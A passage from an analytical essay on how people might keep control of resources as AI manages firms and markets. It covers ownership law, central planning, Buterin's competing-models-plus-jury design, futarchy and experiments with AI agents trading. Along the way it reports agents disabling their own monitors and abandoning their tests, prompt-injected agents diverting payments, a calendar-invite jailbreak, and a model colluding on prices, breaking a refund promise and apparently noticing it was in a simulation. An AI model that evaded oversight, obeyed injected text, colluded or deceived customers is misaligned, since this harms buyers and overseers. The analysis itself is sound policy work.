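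The name "strategy-stealing" comes from games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. They would both win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have one. Christiano's assumption is that people can copy AI in a similar way, so that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money, so that people can decide later what to use it for.

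*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* argues that because people have all the power now, they can lose it only by giving some away in a form they can't get back. If they lose it without wanting to, they must have made a mistake as a group, but no individual has to have made one. A firm that delegates to AI because its competitors do may be acting sensibly, even if all the firms together give away power that none of them wanted to lose.

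The computer engineer Wei Dai challenged the assumption in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that an AI that accepts correction will go along with its owner's mistakes, while an unaligned AI has no owner to hold it back. He added that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the owner doesn't need to choose the strategy. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, she can tell it to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits. He did worry that people would give their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

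Christiano's reply keeps the owner competitive, but it relies on the machine to judge whether she is still in control. That requires a great deal of trust, which the agents that switched off their own monitors in October 2026 haven't earned. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to safety relies less on trust and more on limits, but a limited system may grow more slowly than one without limits. People who choose their approach could lose some of the equality that Christiano's argument needs.

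### What shareholders can do about managers

Owners have had a similar problem with human managers for a century. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They classified 44 percent of these companies, with 58 percent of the group's wealth, as controlled by their managers. Shares in these companies were spread so widely that no shareholder had enough votes to challenge the managers, who decided how to use the factories even though shareholders still legally owned the companies and received the dividends.

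Owners give managers discretion to deal with events that nobody foresaw. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of a manager who has to buy raw materials. An owner could order her to buy at a fixed price, but the market price might fall, or the supplier might turn out to be unreliable. As machines learn to handle more of these events, Fagan expects the human manager to become more like a trustee, who looks after property and makes few business decisions.

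Shareholders have four main remedies against managers who ignore them:

- **Voting.** They elect the directors and can replace them. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board after persuading much larger funds to vote with it.
- **Selling.** An owner who dislikes a company's plans can leave, and if enough others do the same, the share price falls.
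- **Takeover.** A low share price lets a rival buy the company cheaply and dismiss its managers.
- **Suing.** Managers owe the company duties of loyalty and care, though American courts rarely punish an honest decision that turned out badly.

These remedies would work unevenly against an AI manager. It would be easy to dismiss in one respect, because it has no contract to pay off and no friends on the board. But a new board would gain little if every available replacement ran on the same model, or if nobody was left who could judge a business plan. Selling the shares would leave their new owner with the same manager. Shareholders who sued would have to target the directors who appointed the AI, because the AI owes no legal duties, and the directors could say that they had relied on the best adviser available.

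The comparison with managers also has an important limit, because the managers who took control from shareholders in Berle and Means's account were people. Even a thoroughly selfish executive wants houses, holidays and schools for his children, so the economy kept producing things for people. An AI manager that escaped its owners' control might want none of those things.

### How a small share could grow

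A simple calculation shows how command could pass to AI without anyone taking property from people. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose people direct 95 percent of all assets, which grow by 3 percent a year. AI systems reinvest the other 5 percent at their own discretion, and these assets grow by 8 percent. After *t* years, the share that AI directs is

5 × 1.08^*t* / (5 × 1.08^*t* + 95 × 1.03^*t*).

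The share of assets that people don't direct is about 18 percent after 30 years and reaches half after about 62. By then the assets people still direct are worth more than six times what they were at the start, so people could become much richer while losing half their command. Several rules would slow or stop this change, and one common habit would speed it up.

| What happens | AI-directed share after 30 years | When it reaches half |
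|---|---|---|
| AI reinvests all its returns | 18% | After 62 years |
| The state taxes a quarter of AI's returns and spends the money | 11% | After 103 years |
| AI pays half its returns to people, who spend them | 7% | After 305 years |
| AI pays half its returns to people, who invest them at 3% | 6% | Never |
| A limit on reinvestment holds AI's growth to 3% | 5% | Never |
| AI reinvests everything, and people hand over another 1% of their own assets each year | 52% | After 29 years |

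Payouts do much more in the long run if people invest them. If people spend the money, their assets still grow more slowly than AI's, at 3 percent a year compared with 4. If they invest it, AI's share of assets never passes 20 percent, because at that level the payouts would add 1 percent a year to people's assets, enough to make them grow as fast as AI's.

The danger in the last row is probably the most realistic. Handing over 1 percent a year would feel like ordinary delegation, but it more than halves the time until AI directs half of all assets. A law that dealt only with AI's profits would not cover this delegation.

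Under Christiano's assumption, the gap between 3 and 8 percent would not exist. If AI invested people's money just as well, their assets would also grow by 8 percent, and the AI-directed share would stay at 5 percent. But people need to spend some of their money to live. If that spending cut their growth to 6 percent a year, the AI-directed share would still reach half, though only after about 158 years. The calculation also overstates how quickly the AI-directed share would grow, because a five-point gap is unlikely to last for 62 years. As AI-directed investment became a large part of the economy, it would run short of unusually profitable opportunities.

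Davidson argues that gradual problems give people time to respond, and a share that takes 30 years to reach 18 percent would give them time, but they would have to measure that share. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They favour taxes on AI revenue and limits on AI ownership, but regard them as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind countries without such rules.

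### What the law could let AI own

The simplest rule is that AI can own nothing. This is already the position almost everywhere, and some American states have made it explicit. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI from owning property or serving as a company officer. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested creating a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but in 2020 it said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

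Such laws keep legal ownership with people, but they don't stop AI from managing what people own. Since 2021, Wyoming has let algorithms manage certain companies. A company is already a legal person, so an AI that runs one can use its bank account and sign its contracts without being a legal person itself.

Property can also end up without a human owner, by accident or design. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects the fees. If the record of its ownership disappeared, it could keep running indefinitely, and nobody would pay tax on its income. The economist Tyler Cowen has pointed out that owners might also renounce their AI to enjoy its services tax-free. Fagan proposes giving every such system an owner. The owner should be its creator or, if nobody can trace the creator, whoever first takes custody of it, with a bounty where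 the search costs more than the system is worth. The rule would keep more assets within reach of tax and the courts, if somebody could find and decrypt the software.

A second option is to let AI run companies that people own. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Current law doesn't quite allow this. Delaware, for example, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. An A-corp's owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise the company's actions only with that certificate. The manager could grant narrower permissions to other AI systems. After an accident, investigators could trace the action to the A-corp and from there to its owner.

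Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to obey the law out of self-interest. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so a fine would hurt it. Managers would choose their subordinates carefully, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. But competition could also work against the owners, because an A-corp that keeps its profits will have more to spend on computing power than one that pays them out. Competition may therefore favour managers who pay their owners as little as they can, leaving the owners in much the same position as Berle and Means's shareholders. A law that required minimum payouts and let owners revoke the certificate at any time would give them much more command.

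One bold option is to give AIs legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with its own goals has a reason to attack first if people can switch it off or rewrite it, and that people who expect an attack have a reason to switch it off sooner. If AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue, the two sides could trade instead. Both would gain from each deal and would lose future deals by fighting. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the policy would cost little if AI turned out to be aligned, because an aligned AI could give its income to people.

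Letting AI own property might be a reasonable bargain with an AI that people could no longer control, but it would reduce people's command of resources. An AI with its own property would not have to pay anything out (the first row of the table). People could still tax it, but they couldn't take its assets back whenever they disliked how it used them, because AI would have no reason to keep the peace if its rights were unreliable. The bargain also holds only while people have something AI wants to buy. While AI systems remain tools, people have more command at less risk if they ban AI ownership and pay close attention to who directs the assets.

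### Control by everyone or by a few owners

All these rules could succeed in keeping humans in command of resources and still leave most people without influence. If a thousand families owned every AI company, they could change what the economy produced and withdraw resources from anything they disliked. Davidson considers this kind of outcome much more plausible than the disempowerment of everybody. He can easily see how most people might lose control, but he finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would lose control of AI that served them faithfully.

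Ownership is already very unequal. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 10 percent of American households hold close to 90 percent of the shares that households own, and the poorest half hold about 1 percent. Voting power can be even more concentrated. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but controls most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each.

AI could widen the gap between rich and poor. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that when every investor has software that can analyse all public information, access to capital becomes the main advantage. Investors may then do best by pooling their money and letting a few people or AI agents direct it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) adds that rich people and companies can afford more capable agents, and cites early studies in which such agents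 negotiated significantly better deals. Christiano's symmetry would then hold between AI and its owners but not between rich and poor people.

Economic models can hide this distinction. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, measures human economic power as

*P* = *wL* / (*wL* + *w′L′*),

where *w* and *L* are the wage and quantity of human labour, and *w′* and *L′* are the same for AI. His measure falls towards zero as AI takes over the work. But it counts only income from labour, so it would be zero in an economy where AI did all the work and every citizen owned an equal share of the companies. It would also be zero if one man owned them all. It is a good measure of what workers lose, but it can't tell these two economies apart.

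Stiefenhofer's proposed remedies are a basic income, progressive taxes on AI capital, and public or cooperative ownership. A basic income lets people influence what companies produce by choosing what to buy, but it gives them no vote on what companies do with their profits. Public or cooperative ownership can give them that vote, if they or somebody who answers to them can use it.

Norway's oil fund shows both the promise and the limits of public ownership. The state owns the fund, which holds about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Under rules that parliament approved, the fund has refused to invest in tobacco companies and many coal companies, so Norwegians have withdrawn resources from uses they reject. But in November 2025, parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules. The government feared the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest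 technology companies, which had become a big part of its value.

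## What markets can and cannot do for human control

Norway's oil fund owns shares in thousands of companies, but nobody at the fund or in parliament tells those companies how much steel to order or what to charge for shoes. Companies use market prices to make most such decisions. If AI takes over most of these decisions, AI systems could keep buying and selling as companies do now, or a single system could plan production for everybody. Economists debated central planning long before computers could attempt it, and they explained what information a planner would need.

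### What prices do

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a state that owned every factory would choose between two ways of doing the same job. Suppose it wants to build a railway across a mountain range. A tunnel needs more labour and explosives, while a longer track round the mountains needs more steel, and more fuel every year. Engineers can list these quantities, but they can't add tonnes of steel to hours of work. A private company would compare the costs in money. Mises argued that the state couldn't, because prices for machines and steel mills come from trade between owners, and the state is the only owner.

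The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for steel, raise it if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up.

Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the harder problem was knowledge. Much of the knowledge that matters in business is local and short-lived, such as the fact that a certain ship is about to sail half empty. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) explains that the obstacle to planning is therefore deeper than inefficiency, because no single mind ever has all the knowledge that a rational plan would need. Prices let people respond to facts they have never heard of. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on other continents use less of it without knowing why.

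Mathematical work supports Hayek up to a point. According to *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013), in some situations traders who respond to one another over several rounds need exponentially less communication than a planner who collects everyone's information at once. But according to a footnote in the paper, a planner who adjusts prices round by round, as Lange proposed, can essentially simulate a market. An AI that communicated continually with every company in the country would be much more like Lange's planner than like the one in the proofs.

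### Whether AI could do without them

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that very advanced AI would weaken Hayek's case in two ways. First, it turns know-how into data that a company can copy. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn such things from its tills. Second, AI lets one office take in far more information before deciding.

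Their model compares a chain whose head office owns all the shops with one whose managers own them. Suppose there are *N* shops, and head office can process information about *K* of them. Coordination by head office makes a manager's extra effort *λ* times as valuable, and a manager working alone would get a fraction *α* of the value that the same effort has in partnership with head office. Once managers' local knowledge can be copied, central ownership is sure to be better if

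*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 shops and an *α* of 0.2, if head office can keep track of only 20 shops, coordination has to make effort about six times as valuable to justify head office owning them all. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, an increase of just over 20 percent is enough. But where managers' knowledge can't be copied, the managers should own the shops under this model, which matches Hayek's answer.

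Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of the market has grown from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. But most of that growth came before generative AI, and a chain that plans every shop still buys flour at a market price and can lose customers to other chains. Its planners get much of their information from the market around them, and they would lose that information if they planned the whole economy.

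AI could also move knowledge in the opposite direction, from head office to local owners. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much of a franchise's know-how is at head office, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work follows a manual. A restaurant owner with good AI might forecast demand well enough to leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen but expect central control to win where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

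Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* stresses Hayek's later claim that competition creates knowledge as well as passing it on. Copying knowledge doesn't answer this further argument. Sony's Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 even though company surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. No planner could have collected the missing information, because people didn't want a Walkman until it existed.

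A planner could launch experimental products too, and an AI planner could launch thousands, but it would also choose which experiments to run. In a market, an inventor whom one company turns down can go to another, or to an investor willing to lose money on a strange idea.

Even some people who build AI agree with Hayek. DBx (2026), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as saying that planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because people hold productive knowledge privately and acquire it through their work. The post adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can, but this comparison is too quick because AI, unlike an abacus, can read a retail chain's sales records. Simulations haven't settled the matter either. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planners with a market in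 a computer model, but states that the model doesn't yet test them on a common problem of discovery, the area where Hayek thought markets had the advantage.

### One objective or many refusals

In *Max*, Parson (2020) avoids the argument about computing power by assuming it is unlimited. He imagines an AI called Max that runs a country's economy for the good of its people, and considers three versions.

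- **Quantity Max** tells every company what it will receive and what it must produce. Parson rejects this version because human managers would still cut quality, skim off supplies and hide what they were doing.
- **Price Max** sets every price and leaves companies to organise their own work. Managers then have a reason to be efficient, but Max has to estimate for himself everything that bargaining would have revealed.
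- **Pigovian Max** lets buyers and sellers agree a price and then adds a tax or subsidy for the effect on other people. (The name comes from the economist Arthur Pigou.) If two companies agree on $100 for a tonne of chemicals that does $30 of damage to a river, Max charges the buyer $130.

Parson finds the Pigovian version the most promising. So even with unlimited computing power, he would rather start from market prices than replace them.

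Max also needs a goal. Parson thinks Max might not need a complete definition of a good society if he only corrects for pollution, monopoly and poor information. A more ambitious Max would need one. Parson suggests that this definition could be reduced to four settings: how much to dislike inequality, how much weight to give the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how to weigh economic welfare against everything else.

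Small changes in these settings would have large effects. Suppose Max is considering a flood barrier that will prevent $1 million of damage 50 years from now. If he discounts the future at 1 percent a year, that benefit is worth about $608,000 today. At 5 percent it is worth about $87,000, and he probably won't build the barrier. The same setting would affect every forest, school and pension in the country.

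A plan could therefore be efficient and still leave most people with very little control. If voters could choose and change Max's settings, the majority would have real control, but anyone who disagreed with the majority would have no alternative. In a market, shoppers who dislike how a company treats its hens can buy other eggs without persuading anyone or giving a reason. Parson keeps some of this freedom, because Max never tells people what to consume, though he may charge them a lot for a third drink.

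Refusing to buy works only if there is another seller and the buyer has money to spend, which many people may lack if AI does the work they were paid for. When an AI agent does the shopping, the agent also makes most of the decisions about what to refuse.

### Many systems answer and people check a sample

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a way to use competition between AI systems without leaving the judgement to them. In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025), an essay on his own website, people supply a small number of careful judgements and AI does the rest. Applied to a charity that wants to divide a fund among 1,000 software projects, it could work like this:

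1. The charity publishes the question, and anyone may enter an AI system that proposes a share for every project.
2. A panel of people studies a small random sample of the projects and decides what each deserves.
3. The charity compares each system's proposals with the panel's decisions on the sample.
4. The systems that came closest get the most weight in dividing the whole fund, and their owners get a reward.

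The systems have no information about which projects the panel will study, so they have to assess every project carefully. In *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, an Ethereum Foundation employee compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to mark but can only get through 100. The foundation was then running two such competitions, one to divide money among the open-source projects Ethereum depends on and the other to find digital wallets that belonged to bots.

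Buterin wants many systems partly because a single one is an easy target. In September 2025, after a researcher showed that a calendar invitation with hidden commands could make ChatGPT leak private data, he warned against letting one AI hand out funds. The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes his prediction that "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever the AI might read it. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its rules. If Albania's Diella ever scored bids, a bidder could hide such text in a tender document. ForkLog reports that Buterin again proposed an open market of competing models with a human jury instead. A trick that worked on one model might fail on the others, and their owners would have a reason to expose it.

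Some entrants will try to cheat, for instance by favouring projects their owners have a stake in. A deposit can make this unprofitable. Suppose a dishonest answer gains $100 if nobody checks it. The panel checks 2 percent of answers and recognises every dishonest one it checks. A cheat who is caught loses both the $100 and the deposit. On average, cheating brings in 0.98 × $100 = $98 and costs 0.02 times the deposit, so the deposit must be more than $98 / 0.02 = $4,900.

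The figure rises quickly if the panel makes mistakes.

| Share of answers checked | Share of dishonest answers the panel recognises | The deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | $900 |
| 2% | All | $4,900 |
| 2% | 60% | $8,233 |
| 2% | 13.6% | $36,665 |

The last row uses the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A panel with time to study a few cases should do much better than testers halfway through a long session. This is the main attraction of Buterin's design, which relies on people for cases they can still examine carefully.

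Deposits have drawbacks, though. Each answer needs its own deposit, because if one deposit of $4,900 covered 1,000 dishonest answers that all arrived before the panel met, the cheat would gain about $98,000 and lose only $4,900. But separate deposits for 1,000 answers would tie up $4.9 million, which would keep out small developers. Honest entrants would also lose an average of $4.90 per answer submitted if the panel wrongly condemned one in 20 of the honest answers it checked.

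A deposit works only on someone who minds losing it. Owners do, and they can choose or retrain their systems to avoid the loss. A deposit would have had no effect on the OpenAI agents that gave up their own tests in July 2026 to help the "swarm".

The panel also defines success, so the systems that best predict its judgments, including its prejudices, will win. If one project in 1,000 is a fraud, a random sample of 20 will probably miss it. If most entrants run on the same underlying model, there is much less competition than there would be among the same number of independent systems. The charity still keeps more control than a manager who approves every payment without reading, since it can change the panel, question or winner without rebuilding anything.

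### Voting on goals and betting on policies

Buterin's essay also discusses futarchy, an older idea from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), Hanson proposed that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that betting markets decide which policies would raise it.

Suppose the measure is average life expectancy and somebody proposes building 50 clinics. Traders bet in two markets. Bets in one pay out according to life expectancy if the clinics go ahead, and the organisers refund them if not. Bets in the other pay out only if the clinics don't go ahead. If the price in the first market is clearly higher, the proposal becomes law.

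Futarchy fits the idea of AI as a tool unusually well because people would still choose the goal, while AI systems could do nearly all the betting. Systems that forecast badly would run out of money. But people would have to express the goal as a number, so futarchy shares Max's problem. For example, a government that maximised life expectancy might neglect pain.

A more technical objection is that the two prices may not measure a policy's effect. Suppose a company will make $100 million if demand holds up and $40 million if it collapses, and the chance of collapse is 20 percent. Closing an old factory would add $10 million in either case. But the directors see the order book before anyone else, and traders expect them to close the factory only if demand has collapsed.

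The market for "close" should then settle at $50 million and the market for "keep open" at $100 million. Both prices are correct, since they match what the company will earn on average in each case. Anyone who read them as advice would conclude that closing the factory costs $50 million, when it actually adds $10 million.

The bias is smaller if the prices determine the decision, because directors can't act on secret information. Even so, traders may treat a policy's adoption as a sign of what other traders know. Hanson thinks organisers can fix this, for example by letting insiders trade or by deciding some cases at random. If bets counted only when a lottery determined the decision, the prices would reflect the decision's effects. But the company would sometimes have to close a factory because of a lottery, and few boards would agree to that for important decisions.

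Practical experience with futarchy comes mostly from cryptocurrency projects. MetaDAO has used conditional markets to accept or reject proposals since 2023, with the price of its own token as the measure of success. Optimism tried such markets in 2025 to choose grant recipients. The bettors used play money, and their forecasts of growth were several times too high. This result is weak evidence against futarchy with real money, but it is a reason to try futarchy on small decisions first.

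### What happens when AI agents trade

Markets give people control only if sellers compete and buyers can tell good offers from bad ones. Researchers have begun to test whether these conditions hold when AI agents do the trading.

In 2025, Microsoft built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. In the first experiments, 100 agents acted for customers who wanted things like a meal or a home repair, and 300 acted for businesses. The customers' agents searched, exchanged messages, compared offers and paid. With perfect search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. Their results were worse when the search gave them up to 100 options instead of three, because most agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found.

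The agents also tended to accept the first reasonable offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues estimated that answering fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. They then let some businesses cheat by inventing awards or hiding instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, but hidden instructions led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send all their payments to the cheating businesses.

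These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may shop better. But if agents buy from whoever answers first, companies will invest in answering first, and what customers want will have less influence on what companies make.

In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals. Anthropic secretly gave some people a stronger model, and those people got better prices. The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They could have complained or switched only if they had known they were getting worse prices.

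Running a business has proved harder for AI than shopping. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a model make the main decisions for a small shop in 2025. The shop did not make a profit. In some later tests, agents made money in ways their customers would object to.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers' software can learn to keep prices high even if nobody asks it to. Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by having simple learning programs set prices for competing companies in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices and adjusted them based on its profit. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had given them any information about the market.

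With two companies, profits typically ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. To find out why, the economists forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and then both gradually raised their prices back to the high level. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together. Adding more companies weakened the effect but did not remove it.

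These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market that hardly changed, so programs used by real companies might never have learned it. Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that some have. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software, mostly around the middle of 2017, the year it became widely available in Germany. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both had adopted it.

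Language models can arrive at high prices without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and let them set prices for 300 rounds. The agents soon settled well above the competitive price, though their instructions didn't mention collusion. Small changes in the instructions affected prices, which were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the agents were reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

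Newer models have colluded more openly. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business, reported on a simulation in which models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, wrote to its competitors and got them to agree on prices. It also promised a customer a refund and never paid it. At times the model appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved better in a real business.

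Telling agents not to collude may do little. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models competed by choosing how much to produce. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs. Prohibiting collusion in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When separate software watched for signs of coordination and imposed penalties according to published rules, severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs.

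Collusion between sellers' AI agents is an unusual failure of control because every owner may be satisfied. Each agent pursues the goal it was given, the owner can switch it off at any time, and profits are up. The buyers lose control, since they can't switch to a cheaper seller if every seller's software has learned to keep prices high. American law makes this hard to correct because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices but not from arriving at high prices separately.

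In the clearest American case so far, the Justice Department accused RealPage of collecting private data from competing landlords and using it to recommend rents to all of them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data in this way. That rule wouldn't have stopped Calvano's programs, which shared no data.

### Separate economies for agents

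One response is to let agents trade with each other, but with a barrier between their economy and the human one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Nenad Tomašev and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, classify agent economies by whether people designed them or they grew unplanned, and by how easily money and trouble can pass between them and the human economy. They think the most likely outcome at present is an unplanned economy with very little separating it from the human one. A crash in the agent economy could then spread quickly to the human economy.

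They prefer that people design these markets deliberately. One suggestion is to give every user's agents the same amount of a special currency and have them bid for scarce resources. For example, a university could share out time on its supercomputer by giving each researcher's agent 1,000 credits a month. An agent could save its credits for a deadline, or spend them to outbid others for time on a busy afternoon. A professor with a large grant would start with the same number of credits as a student. If the agents found a way to cheat or drove bids absurdly high, the university could cancel the month's trades, and nobody would have lost any money.

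The same currency could direct agents towards a public goal. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "mission economy". A government might pay credits for progress on a disease and let the agents divide up the work through trade.

The barrier is the weak point. Once credits are valuable, students will sell theirs to the professor for real money, and the equal shares will be gone by the end of term. The university could forbid this, but the agents could disguise a sale as a swap of favours. A completely closed economy would be safer but nearly useless, because the agents' work has to reach people eventually. A designer can more realistically control the crossing points, by limiting how much can be converted in a day and requiring human approval for the largest transfers.

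### What a market leaves out

Even in a well-designed market with honest agents, people's influence depends on how much money they will spend, so some wishes go unmet. Suppose 1,000 families in a valley would each pay up to $20 a year to keep a river full, and a data centre would pay $50,000 to drain it for cooling. The families would easily win a vote, but they can raise only $20,000, so the data centre gets the water. AI agents would reach the same result faster and at lower cost.

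Market prices also leave out harm to people outside the sale, such as when waste from production poisons a stranger's well, unless liability or a tax like Pigovian Max's makes somebody pay for it.

Speed causes a different problem. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the textbook *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's, probably because the seller didn't have the book and would have to buy it from the competitor. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent. By the time the biologist Michael Eisen had worked out what was happening, one price had passed $23 million.

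Both programs did exactly what their owners had told them to do, and nobody was hurt because nobody had to buy the book. At that rate, a price of $100 reaches $23 million in about 52 rounds. The booksellers' programs changed their prices roughly once a day, so a person had weeks to notice, but agents that changed them every second would reach $23 million in under a minute. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically in such cases, but most goods don't pass through an exchange. The booksellers would have had to set a maximum price in their own software beforehand, which takes one line of code.
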